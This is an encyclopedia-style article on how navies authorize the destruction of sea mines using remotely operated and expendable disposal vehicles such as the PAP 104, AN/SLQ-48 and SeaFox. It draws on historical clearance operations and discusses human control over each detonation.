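# Human authorization of mine destruction by remotely operated and expendable disposal vehicles

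## How a sonar contact becomes a destroyed mine

In remote mine disposal, a naval crew sends a small uncrewed underwater vehicle to inspect a suspected sea mine and, if it is one, destroy it with an explosive charge. Navies adopted the technique to keep ships and divers away from mines. Usually a person watches live video from the vehicle, judges whether the object is a mine and orders the detonation. Automatic equipment handles much of the rest, including a growing share of the navigation and of the search through sonar images.

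A sea mine is an explosive charge left in the water to damage passing ships. The British website Vernon Link sorts mines by their position in the water, whether they move and what sets them off. A moored mine has a buoyant case that holds the explosive and floats on a steel cable tied to a heavy weight on the seabed. A bottom mine is heavier than water and lies on the seabed. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, while an influence mine reacts to a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure it causes. Yves Dupont, a Belgian navy captain, put the world's stock at more than 250,000 mines of 300 types in a personal lecture to a Belgian academy, *Evolution de moyens de lutte contre les mines* (2014).

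Crews can deal with mines already in the water by sweeping or hunting. A sweeping ship or helicopter tows cutters that sever mooring cables, or gear that imitates a ship's magnetic field and noise so that influence mines explode behind it. A hunting crew locates and examines objects one at a time, then avoids, removes or destroys each one. *Mine Warfare* (1996), a U.S. Navy and Marine Corps doctrine manual, favors hunting wherever the seabed and water allow it, because a hunting ship can detect a mine before coming within range of the mine's sensors, while a sweeping ship generally has to pass over the mine first. Hunting also works regardless of how the enemy has set the firing mechanism. It works badly where mud has buried the mines or the bottom is full of other objects.

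### From the first echo to an exact position

The search starts with low-frequency sonar, which has a long range but gives a coarse picture. At this stage the operator knows only that something is there, and calls it a contact. To classify it, the crew switches to a higher frequency, which has a shorter range but shows finer detail, and studies the acoustic shadow, the area behind the object that the sound does not reach. The shadow's outline is often the best evidence of the object's shape. The crew may also move the ship to view the object from another side.

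Each sonar contact is classified as minelike or nonminelike. Under U.S. Navy and Marine Corps doctrine, a contact that the operator cannot confidently call nonminelike counts as minelike until identification proves otherwise.

The crew then fixes the contact's position as precisely as it can. The American standard is a thousandth of a minute of latitude and longitude, or a little under two metres in latitude. Precision matters because a different unit may return to the object. American crews call it "blow as you go" when the ship that detects a mine also destroys it before moving on. In the alternative, nicknamed "bumper pool", one unit searches and another comes later to identify and neutralize, which lets the searchers cover more water. Relocating a contact used to take a long time and sometimes failed. By the mid-1990s, satellite navigation had made it routine to get a ship or boat back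 to the right spot. The satellite signal does not reach a submerged vehicle, so the last stretch still depends on sonar.

### Why navies want to see the object

A sonar image is made from echoes and shows limited detail. Dupont calculates that a side-looking sonar at 400 kilohertz with an antenna 1.5 metres long has a beam 0.15 degrees wide, so at 150 metres it cannot separate points less than 0.39 metres apart along the vehicle's track. An object one metre across therefore covers only two or three resolution cells in that direction. Resolution across the track is much finer, a few centimetres for the sonar on Belgian minehunters, but with so few cells along the track, a boulder, an oil drum or a lost anchor can still be mistaken for a mine.

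Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes of successive pulses as though one much longer antenna had received them, so its resolution along the track, unlike that of conventional sonar, does not worsen with distance. The better images have made automatic target recognition practical. Dupont describes software that cleans noise from the image, outlines the echo and shadow, compares their measurements with a template for each type of mine, and calculates a confidence level for the match. When confidence is low, the vehicle can look again from other angles or mark the object and leave the decision to the operator. Designers can easily push the detection rate to 99 percent, Dupont says, but this usually causes more false alarms, and too many make the automatic procedure of little use. He nevertheless judged in 2014 that automatic detection had become reliable, but his evidence concerns shape,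 and a harmless object can have the shape of a mine.

According to the French Ministry of Defence's chart *Guerre des mines*, crews must visually identify every sonar echo they have classified as a possible mine, using either a camera vehicle or divers. Elsewhere on the chart, identification follows classification "in case of doubt", which may amount to the same rule, since an object classified as a possible mine is by definition in doubt. The U.S. Navy and Marine Corps give two reasons for optical identification. It saves charges and effort that crews would otherwise use on harmless objects, and it keeps a commander from concluding that there is a minefield where there is none.

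The camera has to come close to a contact because seawater scatters light quickly, and bubbles, marine life and suspended matter reduce visibility further. The American disposal vehicle of the 1990s, the AN/SLQ-48, carried lights, a television camera and a short-range sonar for the final approach, and it needed 30 to 45 minutes on average for each contact. Ten contacts would take between five and seven and a half hours, even if none were mines.

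### Charges and vehicles

Once the crew has identified a contact as a mine, they can try to detonate or disable it. In countermining, an explosive charge makes the mine's own explosive detonate in full. In the other method, a charge breaks the firing mechanism or splits and floods the case, leaving the mine on the bottom, inert but in one piece. The word "neutralization" commonly covers both methods, though the American manual reserves it for the second. Countermining leaves little doubt about the outcome and nothing minelike for the next sonar search to find, but it requires a larger charge or one closer to the mine.

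The older way of countermining is to set off a charge beside the mine so that the blast detonates it. In the French procedure, the vehicle places the charge against a bottom mine and the crew recovers the vehicle. The minehunter then moves away and drops a grenade in its wake to set off the charge. The other way is to fire a shaped charge into the mine. The charge's hollow front, usually lined with metal, concentrates the explosion's energy into a narrow jet. The Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg says on its *Minesniper Mk III* page that the vehicle's charge penetrates the surface of the mine and ensures a full detonation of the explosive inside. If the jet hits the explosive, a small shaped charge has the same effect as a large charge set off beside the mine.

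Disposal vehicles fall roughly into two types. A reusable vehicle, such as the PAP 104, leaves its charge at the mine and returns to the ship. An expendable neutralizer, such as SeaFox, has a built-in charge and is destroyed in the explosion. Some navies now want both. *The Belgian – Dutch replacement MCM programme* (Hock, 2022) describes a disposal system for the new Belgian and Dutch minehunters with a reusable vehicle for identification and a separate expendable one for neutralization, so the crew does not have to send an explosive charge to every contact that turns out to be a rock. Kongsberg sells an unarmed version of the Minesniper for training and inspection, which handles like the armed one.

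The type of vehicle affects what the person who gives the order can know. A vehicle that lays a charge returns to the ship before the explosion, so some time passes between the last look at the mine and the detonation. An expendable neutralizer can keep its camera on the mine until the charge fires, as long as the link to the ship holds. The operator can break off at the last moment, but may identify the mine, aim and fire within a single approach.

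The AN/SLQ-48 could carry cutters to sever a moored mine's cable, but the mine then rose and drifted, usually still working, and divers had to destroy it with a charge. *Mine Warfare and Mine Countermeasures*, a National Academies review from the 1990s, warned that when the same vehicle attacked a bottom mine, it could leave behind an object that still looked like a mine on sonar, along with an unexploded charge that might go off later.

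The sequence includes a check afterwards that the mine has been neutralized. When the mine itself detonates, sonar can be enough, because the explosion leaves scattered debris around a crater several metres wide, according to the French chart. A smaller neutralizing charge leaves no such traces, and the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps want a diver or vehicle to go back and confirm the result. Commanders may postpone this inspection when time is short.

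### Four decisions

It is easy to speak of "authorizing" the destruction of a mine as if it were one act. In fact people, or software, make at least four separate judgments along the way:

- that the object is a mine;
- that it should be destroyed now;
- that the charge is in the right place;
- that a contact is harmless and needs no further attention.

A person usually identifies the contact from video, helped by sonar and knowledge of mine types. A mistake wastes a charge or blows up something that should have been left alone, such as a wreck or a pipeline fitting.

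A crew can be certain that an object is a mine and still have good reason not to detonate it immediately. French crews destroy mines on the spot or move them out to sea first, depending on how near they are to houses or submarine cables. When divers cannot move an explosive, the French navy secures the area and scares off wildlife before the detonation, according to a 2015 issue of its magazine *Cols Bleus*. Crews may also need to recover mines for intelligence. If a sweeping operation is to follow, the American manual makes recovering several mines to learn their settings one of the commander's highest priorities. Mines outside the shipping route can wait. Sometimes the crew that identifies the mines leaves their destruction to others. Retired U.S. Navy captain Sam Howard, who commanded a minehunter, told Military Times in March 2026 that ships would confirm mines with a tethered vehicle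 and that, once they had mapped a large number, a minesweeper or helicopter could set them off with acoustic or magnetic gear.

How to place the charge is the most technical of the four judgments, and the pilot normally makes it. It matters more with a shaped charge, which can pierce the case but leave the mine live if the angle is poor.

Dismissing a contact gets the least attention, but an error there may be the most dangerous because it leaves a working mine in water that ships will treat as safe. A crew can dismiss an object after seeing it on camera, but operators probably dismiss far more at the sonar console, and no vehicle inspects the objects they class as nonminelike. If software does the classifying, a 99 percent detection rate means that it misses one mine in a hundred, possibly without anyone having looked at the image. Requiring human approval for every detonation does not prevent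 these errors.

### Three arrangements of human control

Discussions of weapons with automatic functions commonly distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select a target and fire by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch.

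These arrangements concern the decision to fire, which is separate from the question of who steers the vehicle. Dupont grades vehicles on a scale, which he calls arbitrary, that runs from direct remote control to preprogrammed movement, then to vehicles that adapt their own plans, and finally to vehicles that cooperate in groups. A vehicle may follow a programmed route to a mine and still wait for a person's approval before it fires. Makers and navies tend to call such a vehicle semi-autonomous.

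Supervision also depends on the communication link. A fibre-optic cable can carry live video to the operator and a stop command back. Without a cable, a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound, which carries far less data over a limited range, so a stop command may arrive too late or not at all. Dupont concedes that nobody can then guarantee the operator direct control at all times if something goes wrong.

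People have never approved individual targets in influence sweeping. Someone decides to sweep an area, and the mines explode as the gear passes, without anyone identifying them first. Few people find this troubling, presumably because the gear carries no warhead and only a mine will explode in response to its signal. A disposal vehicle carries its own explosive to an object that might not be a mine, so the question of approval arises for each object.

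Dupont wanted to keep the human at the centre because he believed only a human bears responsibility; he thought it too early to prosecute a machine without free will. He also required that the operator be able to understand and foresee how the systems will act together; an operator who presses a button without that understanding is only nominally in the loop.

### Who sits where

According to the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps, the pilot steers the vehicle into the beam of the ship's sonar, and the sonar operator, who can follow both the vehicle and the contact, directs it to the area of the contact. The pilot then closes in using the vehicle's own sonar and television picture, and so is usually the first person to see the mine.

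The manual's description of the vehicle does not specify who gives the order to fire. A warship's commanding officer ordinarily holds the authority to use explosives and may delegate it to an officer in the operations room, but navies publish little about how this works in mine disposal. Crews report each mine to a mine countermeasures commander, who is above the ship in the chain of command. Higher command sets the aim of the operation and the level of risk the ships may take. The aim may be a percentage, such as removing 99.5 percent of the mines, because crews generally cannot guarantee that they have found them all.

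Newer systems put these people in different places. The Belgian and Dutch ships are to stay outside the mined area and send in uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. The French Ministry of Defence's *La nouvelle guerre des mines* describes the French-British system, in which a command centre on land prepares and controls the mission and analyses its results, while a ship at sea sends out the equipment that neutralizes the mines. Defence Equipment & Support, the British military's procurement body, describes remote command centres from which Royal Navy personnel control several uncrewed systems. The person who classifies a contact may then be ashore while the one who orders the detonation is aboard a ship. Hock, who led the Belgian-Dutch project, ties the risk in the commander's decision to "the trust we place in technology" and wants every crew member to understand how the systems work before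 relying on them.

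## The PAP 104, a reusable vehicle that leaves a charge beside the mine

The PAP 104 is a reusable French vehicle that lays its charge beside a mine and returns to the ship before the explosion. The initials stand for *poisson auto-propulsé*, or self-propelled fish.

The PAP 104 began with a requirement from GESMA, the French navy's underwater study group for the Atlantic. According to Military Periscope, a subscription weapons database, GESMA wanted a mine disposal device that could work up to 500 metres from its ship, in water 10 to 100 metres deep, for up to 20 minutes. It also had to be silent and almost entirely non-magnetic, presumably because it would go much closer to influence mines than a ship should.

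The alternative was to send a diver. The French Ministry of Defence gives a maximum depth of about 60 metres for divers working from a minehunter and 80 metres from a diving support ship, against 120 metres for the PAP. Diving on a live mine is also dangerous enough that senior commanders want to be involved in the decision. In 1991 a British directive kept the navy's divers away from live drifting mines in the Gulf. Lieutenant Commander David Hosking, who staffed the mine warfare desk at the British joint headquarters, described how the request to change it went from a ship's diving team up to the Joint Commander. His account, in the Royal Navy magazine *Minewarfare and Diving* (1991), was partly a joke, but he called it "not so very far from the truth".

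Sources disagree about when the PAP entered service. *The PAP Mark 5 Optical Fibre Link* (Duranton and Vigne, 1989) gives 1972, while Shephard Media's *ECA to supply consumables for PAP demining ROVs* dates the first deliveries to the French navy to 1977. The earlier date may refer to the first vehicles and the later one to regular deliveries. Duranton and Vigne counted more than 300 vehicles in service on 76 ships in 11 navies by 1989.

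### A sortie from HMS Cattistock

The Royal Navy called its PAPs RCMDS, for remote control mine disposal system. Chief Petty Officer "Pinky" Preston, who drove one from the minehunter HMS Cattistock in March 1991, described a sortie in *Minewarfare and Diving*. The Imperial War Museums film record *HMS Cattistock in the Gulf* confirms that the ship's vehicles were PAPs.

On the evening of 9 March the crew located a moored mine in 29 metres of water. It was already dark, so they plotted the position and carried on searching. The next morning, after refuelling, they went back and soon found it again. The ship hovered while the crew launched the vehicle, which carried a new type of explosive cutter instead of the usual charge. The navy had bought 25 of these cutters from the French for the Gulf operation.

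Preston steered the vehicle into the ship's sonar beam and down to the seabed, where the television picture was good. He then used the sonar screen to find the mine. The ship's mine warfare officer ordered the charge armed, and Preston drove towards the mooring wire. He could see the bar of the cutter across the television picture and had to bring the wire up against it. When the wire was in place, he pressed two red buttons on top of his motor controls. The cutter clamped onto the wire and came away from the vehicle, which rose to the surface for the crew to recover.

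The ship backed off more than 300 yards. After 20 minutes, the cutter's charge of about 620 grams severed the wire, and an Iraqi LUGM 145 contact mine floated up. A diver attached an explosive to it, the team lit a safety fuse and withdrew, and the mine blew up.

Preston mentions one order between the launch and the cut, the order to arm. He does not describe anyone formally declaring the object a mine. He and his shipmates already thought it was one from the previous night's sonar contact, and much of the ship's company had crowded into the operations room to watch the television. The identification could be fairly informal because cutting the wire destroyed nothing. The object would come to the surface, where people could look at it before deciding what to do.

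The crew gets no such second view of a mine on the seabed. The PAP lays a charge large enough to detonate the mine where it lies, so the crew normally sees it only on television.

### Between placing the charge and firing it

A French crew recovers the PAP and moves the ship away before dropping the grenade that sets off the charge. At least two human acts, releasing the charge and dropping the grenade, therefore separate identification from detonation. The captain can hold the grenade back if another vessel enters the area or headquarters decides it wants the mine intact for study.

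Cattistock's cutter apparently worked on a timer, since Preston describes the crew waiting out the 20 minutes and mentions no firing signal. If so, once his two red buttons were pressed, nobody aboard could have stopped the cut, except perhaps by sending the vehicle back. A delay gives the ship time to get clear, but it gives the crew a chance to reconsider only if someone has to act when it ends.

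If the crew decides not to fire after the vehicle has released its charge, an explosive is left beside a live mine, and someone has to go back and deal with both. The 1991 accounts from Cattistock and her sister ship HMS Brocklesby include no case of a crew placing a charge and then deciding against firing it. The crew can still reconsider after laying the charge, but this may seldom matter, because the crew has already made the hard judgment by then.

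The crew also fires without a current picture of the mine. For a bottom mine this probably matters little, since neither the mine nor a heavy charge is likely to move far in a few minutes. A badly placed charge is a bigger worry, because if the crew does not notice the error before the vehicle leaves, they may learn of it only when they find the mine still there after firing.

The American counterpart, the AN/SLQ-48, works in much the same order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *AN/SLQ-48*, the pilot leaves a charge near a mine on the seabed and brings the vehicle back. The ship then fires the charge with a coded sound signal, so here too someone has to give a separate command once the vehicle is out of the way.

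The American vehicle weighs 2,700 pounds, or about 1.2 tonnes, and gets its power from the ship through a cable more than a kilometre long, whereas most disposal vehicles run on batteries. If the cable breaks, the vehicle surfaces by itself and switches on a flashing light. The U.S. Navy put it into service in 1987 and received 57 vehicles, according to the Naval Undersea Museum. At first it could only cut a moored mine loose. A charge package that passed its operational tests in 1996 lets crews destroy moored mines in place, without leaving a floating mine like the one Cattistock's divers had to finish off.

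### The Gulf clearance of 1991

Iraq had laid mines off Kuwait to stop a landing from the sea. *The Gulf wars*, by O'Flaherty, a Royal Navy captain, puts the number later identified at 1,270 and describes more than 30 mine warfare ships from eight countries clearing them after the ceasefire. *The French Naval Campaign off the Kuwaiti Coasts*, from GUST, a university in Kuwait, credits French ships with 213 mines, including 145 that the Sagittaire neutralized in twenty days. It does not separate the mines that PAPs dealt with from those that divers did, so these figures cannot measure the vehicle's performance.

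HMS Brocklesby's record is more useful because it makes that separation. Paul Guiver reported 133 vehicle runs and 51 dives in *Minewarfare and Diving*, writing near the end of the ship's four months of clearance. The crew destroyed 53 mines.

| Mine | Destroyed by vehicle | Destroyed by divers |
|---|---|---|
| LUGM 145 (moored contact mine) | 14 | 24 |
| UDM (bottom influence mine) | 7 | 4 |
| MYaM (moored contact mine) | 2 | 0 |
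| Type not identified | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 28 |

Fewer than one in five vehicle runs ended with the vehicle's charge destroying a mine. Some of the others must have been failed attempts, and many were probably inspections of harmless objects, since Brocklesby's crew had spent a long time finding oil drums, fuel cans and empty ammunition boxes. A reusable vehicle is most useful for such inspections because the operator can decide against placing a charge as often as necessary and lose only the time each trip takes.

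Divers destroyed more than half the mines, after the vehicle or a lookout had identified them, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the PAP. Guiver blames misfiring charges and faulty equipment. On one occasion the crew found its own misfired charge near a mine, along with two more that another minehunter had left there. An order to detonate therefore does not always destroy the mine. When the charge fails, a vehicle or a diver has to go back, and on Brocklesby it was often a diver.

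One detonation happened without any order to fire. In late April a vehicle from Brocklesby identified a LUGM 145 that had failed to separate from its anchor and was lying on the bottom. According to Guiver, the vehicle released its armed charge too close to the mine. The charge probably set the mine off by striking it, and the explosion destroyed the vehicle. O'Flaherty says the vehicle was destroyed by contact with the mine. Guiver, a member of the ship's company, wrote only weeks later, and his account is more specific. In both accounts the mine was correctly identified and the mistake was in handling the vehicle or its charge, which usually gets less attention than the decision to fire.

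### When the camera shows nothing

The French rule requires visual identification, by PAP or by diver, so a person must see a sonar contact before an explosive is used against it. This depends on the object being visible.

In March 2003 British minehunters had to clear the channel to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr so that ships could bring in military supplies and humanitarian aid, and commanders were under pressure to hurry. According to O'Flaherty, the current stirred up so much mud from the soft bed that the cameras on the disposal vehicles became useless. The crews therefore laid a charge beside or on top of any sonar contact that resembled a mine. O'Flaherty does not name the vehicle, but it was almost certainly the PAP, at least on HMS Ledbury, which belonged to the same class as Cattistock and Brocklesby.

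Four of Ledbury's charges set off much larger explosions, which showed that the objects had contained high explosive, though an old shell or bomb could have exploded in the same way. O'Flaherty also considers the tactic validated because a helicopter crew later saw three objects shaped like Manta mines, an anti-invasion type, on the banks at low tide. The sighting is good evidence that there were mines in the area but little evidence of how often the crews were right, and O'Flaherty does not give the total number of contacts they attacked.

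A person still decided on every charge in that channel, but now asked whether the object might be a mine rather than whether it was one. This seems defensible, because a mistake wasted a charge and some time, while a missed mine could sink a ship. It would be harder to defend beside a pipeline or a wreck. The reusable vehicle also made this approach cheaper, because an expendable neutralizer would have been lost on every piece of scrap.

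The French rule, as the ministry states it, has no exception for water like this. But the statement appears on a public chart, and operational orders may well be more flexible.

### Current and time

Even in clear water, currents shorten the time a vehicle can spend at the object. At six knots, the top speed of the AN/SLQ-48, a trip of 500 metres and back takes about five and a half minutes in still water. With a four-knot current running along the route it takes nearly ten, almost half of the 20 minutes in the original French requirement. In the remaining time, the operator must find the object, get a clear view of it and place the charge. The PAP's maker, ECA, advertises the current version, the Mark 6, as able to manoeuvre in strong currents. Ocean News' *ECA Group Secures French Navy PAP Demining ROV Contract* repeats the claim without test results.

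Heat and wind also slowed the work off Kuwait. By May 1991 the heat was forming layers of water that some sonars could not penetrate. Strong winds mixed the layers again, but the hunting had to stop until the winds died down. The same conditions hinder a vehicle that relies on its ship's sonar to reach the target.

The procedure also takes a long time. The crew has to find the contact again, launch the vehicle, bring it back and move the ship away before anything explodes. Cattistock's crew also needed a 20-minute wait and a diver for a single mine. An American crew can identify a contact with SeaFox in 10 to 12 minutes, much faster than with divers or the AN/SLQ-48, according to MarineLink's *SeaFox Makes Minehunting a Breeze* (2013).

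By 2005 the Royal Navy had chosen SeaFox to replace its older vehicles. Colin Sainsbury, who managed weapon systems for its mine countermeasures ships, wrote in *Minewarfare and Diving* (2005) that SeaFox was easier to launch and recover, disposed of mines much more quickly, and had a warhead that was safer to carry aboard. The U.S. Navy is gradually retiring the AN/SLQ-48, according to Military Periscope's *AN/SLQ-48 Mine Neutralization System*. The French kept the PAP longer, and Shephard Media reported that it would serve until the mid-2020s, when systems from the French-British programme would begin to replace it.

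## SeaFox, a vehicle destroyed together with the mine

The German company Atlas Elektronik makes SeaFox, the expendable neutralizer that American minehunters carry alongside the AN/SLQ-48. The crew detonates it from a ship already at a safe distance, without having to recover the vehicle first. Atlas Elektronik's *Mine Identification and Disposal System SeaFox* attributes its faster clearance, compared with recoverable vehicles, to this disposable design.

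SeaFox is 1.31 metres long and weighs 43 kilograms, so a crew can launch it from an inflatable boat or a helicopter. According to the trade website Naval Technology, four reversible motors drive it and a separate thruster lets it hover. It can dive to 300 metres, reach six knots and run for up to 100 minutes.

The pilot works from the vehicle's sonar and camera pictures, sent over a fibre-optic cable, and a searchlight lights the scene for the camera. The warhead is a shaped charge of about 1.4 kilograms, so the pilot has to aim it. Atlas Elektronik claims that the charge detonates all known types of mine.

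The company also sells a reusable inspection version, with a ballast weight in place of the warhead. It is the same size and shape as the combat version but has a rechargeable battery, while the combat version only needs a battery for one trip.

### An inspection round, then a combat round

American crews call the two versions the inspection round and the combat round, and use them one after the other. In the procedure that MarineLink described in 2013, the pilot first sends an inspection round to a position supplied by the ship's sonar. The vehicle's sonar and camera pictures appear on a display in the operations room, where the crew compares them with the ship's sonar record of the area to check that the pilot and the ship's sonar operator are looking at the same object. MarineLink gives a time of 10 to 12 minutes for identifying a contact, including this check, but the article reads like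 promotion and mentions no trials.

The check matters because SeaFox estimates its position by dead reckoning, and the estimate drifts unless sound signals from a transponder correct it. On a seabed strewn with drums and scrap, an error of a few metres can bring the camera to the wrong object. If the pilot sees an oil drum and the mine lies a little farther on, the crew may cross a live mine off its list even though the picture was clear.

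If the object is a mine, the crew prepares a combat round and the pilot makes the trip again. The German navy also uses separate vehicles for inspection and combat. Shephard's *Atlas Elektronik modernizes German minehunters of Class 332* describes a refit of five ships, each with six inspection vehicles and storage racks for 24 combat vehicles.

*Technology Aids Mine Hunting During IMCMEX* (Willis, 2016) describes how the crew of the American minehunter USS Sentry attacked a training mine during an international exercise in the Middle East in April 2016. The crew searched for several days before finding the mine, an inert Mk 36, which is a type of influence mine. Matthew Drees, a junior sailor, piloted a combat round into it and fired. He then sent an inspection round and saw that the charge had collapsed the chamber that housed the mine's sensors. Willis, an officer aboard the ship, concluded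 that the shot would have made a live mine inert.

That is probably right, but the exercise mine could not show whether the jet would have detonated a live mine's main charge. The crew also presumably knew they were looking for a training mine, so the exercise tested how well they could find and hit it more than how well they could identify it.

Drees said that in his three years in the Navy he had never heard of anyone using a combat round. Crews rarely fire these rounds in training, presumably because of the cost, and practise with reusable vehicles instead. George (2020) reported in *Mine Warfare Programs* that the U.S. Navy had delivered a SeaFox simulator in 2019 to make operators more proficient. A pilot may therefore have looked at many objects through the camera before firing at one.

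### What the vehicle does alone

SeaFox can travel to a stored position without anyone steering and use its sonar to find the object there again, within minutes according to its maker, Atlas Elektronik. The pilot can take over at any point or steer the whole way. Atlas Elektronik therefore calls the system semi-autonomous.

The pilot does the rest, using the camera to judge whether the object is a mine, bringing the vehicle to a firing position and setting off the charge. Naval Technology also describes SeaFox as able to detect and classify mines, but this probably means that a crew can do so with its sensors, since Atlas Elektronik leaves identification to the crew. Defense Industry Daily's *Gulf Chokepoint* (2012) describes the warhead as available "at the operator's discretion".

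According to Kongsberg's *The complete modular and portable MCM system*, the Norwegian Minesniper, a similar expendable vehicle, can approach its target automatically. The operator identifies the target on video, marks the aim point with a laser pointer, and only then arms and fires the charge.

The SeaFox pilot does not necessarily decide whether to destroy the mine. Lawrence Heyworth, Sentry's commanding officer, called the pilot "ultimately responsible for putting ordnance on target", which means responsible for placing the charge. *Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method* (Kady, Hoch, Davidson and colleagues, 2016), a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, places the decision to neutralize with the mine countermeasures mission commander. That officer may also prefer another method, such as divers or a helicopter.

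On a small ship one person can hold several of these jobs. Petty Officer Steve Moss, one of two directors of minehunting aboard HMS Bangor, both operated SeaFox and supervised the operations room (UK Ministry of Defence, *HMS Bangor continues work off Libya*, 2011). The captain presumably still had to approve a detonation, but would have relied on a judgment formed largely by Moss, who had also helped to find the object.

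### The price of declining to fire

A combat round, which the Navy abbreviates as C-round, cost about $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. moving submersibles to Persian Gulf to oppose Iran* (2012). "You can't recover a C-round once it's been deployed," Drees told Willis, adding that if one malfunctions, the crew has to send another to blow it up. Until the second vehicle arrives, an unexploded charge lies near what may be a live mine. A broken cable would presumably have the same result.

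A PAP pilot can bring an unused charge back, but once a SeaFox combat round is in the water, the crew has lost the vehicle whether or not the pilot fires. Firing disposes of the live charge and settles any doubt about the object. A pilot who thinks the object is probably a mine therefore has little practical reason to hold fire, unless the explosion could damage something nearby.

Drees was talking about malfunctions. If a crew decided not to destroy the object after launching a working round, the pilot would presumably drive the round clear and detonate it before the battery ran out.

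The inspection round lets the operator decide against destroying an object before using up a combat round. HMS Brocklesby made 133 vehicle runs off Kuwait and destroyed 25 mines. At the 2012 price, a combat round on every run would have cost $13.3 million, compared with $2.5 million for one per mine destroyed. The comparison is rough, because some of the runs were failed attempts that would have used up combat rounds anyway, but most of the difference is the cost of using combat rounds to identify objects.

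Kady and colleagues ran a computer simulation that included rounds lost to malfunctions and rounds spent on harmless objects. They placed 100 mines and 400 other echoes in an area of ten by ten nautical miles and assumed that SeaFox malfunctions in roughly 22 to 38 percent of attempts. Working from a single minehunter, SeaFox took about 89 hours and neutralized 0.77 mines per round used, while the AN/SLQ-48 took 98 hours and neutralized 0.67. Malfunctions affected the results much more than misidentifications did.

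The real performance figures are classified, so these numbers show how the model behaves but are poor evidence of how SeaFox performs. The model also defines misidentification narrowly, as a crew taking a harmless object for a mine and sending a neutralizer. It includes no penalty for damaging a pipeline, and it does not count a mine mistaken for a rock as a misidentification.

Atlas Elektronik has offered another way to avoid the expense. At a London arms fair in 2011, it showed COBRA, a charge that clips onto the front of a reusable SeaFox. According to Shephard's *DSEi 2011* (2011), the charge fastens to the target with nails, a harpoon or magnets, and the vehicle then backs away intact. The company intended it for old ordnance, where disposal is less urgent and cost matters more. Naval Technology reports that a coded radio signal sets off the charge, from up to 22 kilometres away in the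 military version.

COBRA restores the pause that the PAP has between laying a charge and firing it. It also adds remote firing against multiple targets, according to the company's announcement in MarineLink's *ATLAS ELEKTRONIK enhance capabilities of its SeaFox Systems with EOD tool COBRA* (2011). A crew could apparently fix charges to several objects and set them off later, when nobody has any of them on camera.

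### Off Tobruk, 2011

HMS Bangor, a British minehunter, joined the NATO operation off Libya in June 2011 and worked from port to port. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in *HMS Bangor destroys bombs off Libya* (2011) that she had found a large mine and a torpedo near Tobruk, in eastern Libya, and destroyed both with SeaFox. The mine lay at 145 metres, deeper than the French navy sends its divers or the PAP.

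Moss said that the crew had seen several objects about the size of a mine and that two of them "turned out to be real". These were the only two pieces of ordnance the ship cleared in more than 120 days at sea. On a deployment like this one, a minehunter's crew judges most of the objects it examines to be harmless.

Both weapons were old, and corrosion had ruined their firing mechanisms. Lieutenant Commander Neil Marriott, the ship's captain, thought they could still have gone off by accident, "so it was the right thing to do to destroy them". Because the mechanisms no longer worked, identifying a weapon was not enough, and Marriott also had to decide whether it was still dangerous enough to destroy. The front line was far away by then, so he probably had time to think about it.

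The ministry described the demolition charges as "dropped in place" by SeaFox, but SeaFox blows up with its target. Bangor may have used something like COBRA, which had appeared in London three weeks earlier, but loose wording by the press office seems more likely. The ministry was also inconsistent about the mine's weight, which it gave as 2,000 pounds in October and as 2,400 pounds in November, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *HMS Bangor home from Libya mission* (2011).

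### From an uncrewed boat

In the summer of 2012, during the fleet experiment Trident Warrior, the U.S. Navy tried SeaFox from an uncrewed boat in a practice minefield it had laid off Camp Pendleton, California. Marine Technology Reporter's *Atlas North American SeaFox* (2012) describes how one uncrewed boat searched the field with a side-looking sonar. When it detected a minelike object, the team entered the coordinates into SeaFox, and a second uncrewed boat launched the vehicle so that the team could identify the object. SeaFox made more than 15 successful runs against moored and bottom mines in varying sea conditions.

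The team only simulated the neutralization. The runs show that a crew can send SeaFox out and examine a contact with nobody on the launching boat, but not that a command to fire would have reached the vehicle, which is harder to rely on when the pilot is elsewhere. The cable runs only as far as the boat, so the video presumably had to travel the rest of the way by radio. The report also follows the maker's sales text closely and does not give the number of failed attempts.

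### From a helicopter

The U.S. Navy had already adapted SeaFox for the MH-53E heavy helicopter in the early 2000s. *Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS)*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, describes the method. The crew enters the coordinates of a suspected mine, hovers at a safe distance and lowers the vehicle into the water. An operator in the helicopter finds the object again, identifies it over the fibre-optic cable and positions the vehicle to fire its charge into the mine.

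This version has no separate inspection step. The operator identifies the object through the camera of the expendable vehicle, because the reusable vehicle supplied with each system is for training. An MH-53E carries up to four neutralizers, so a crew that starts with a full load and finds that its first contact is a boulder has probably used a quarter of them.

In early tests during development, the system fell short of its requirements for the probability of neutralizing a mine, for reliability and for work in strong currents. In January 2003 the Navy lowered the minimum requirements because the fleet badly wanted the system and further improvement did not seem worth the money. Three months later it declared the system a rapid deployment project, which allowed it to skip the planned operational testing.

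A shortened test in April 2004 replaced the full one. SeaFox met the lowered requirements for neutralization and reliability, but too few vehicles were available when needed. This test did not include strong currents, and SeaFox did not show that it could work satisfactorily at the required depth. The Navy's testers recommended the system for limited use in an emergency, once the Navy had corrected faults in the training and the manuals. DOT&E, however, considered the testing inadequate and expected problems if the helicopters deployed with the system. The Navy acquired seven systems and 70 neutralizers and planned to buy no more.

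DOT&E found the charge lethal against mines comparable to two American moored types, the Mark 6 and the Mark 56, when it detonated in the correct firing position. This requires the operator to hold a small vehicle at the right distance and angle to a mine that may be swaying on its cable. A strong current makes this harder, so the missing test matters more.

These helicopters still had the system in 2012, when the United States feared that Iran would mine the Strait of Hormuz. After an urgent request from General James Mattis, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, the Navy bought dozens more SeaFox vehicles. According to Defense Industry Daily, a contract worth up to $45.6 million also paid for overhauling the helicopter systems and fitting SeaFox to ships. Four MH-53Es and the first of the new vehicles went to the Gulf at about the same time that summer. Archerfish, a British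 vehicle that the Navy had chosen for its smaller MH-60S helicopters, was not yet available in quantity.

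## Archerfish, identifying and destroying mines from a helicopter

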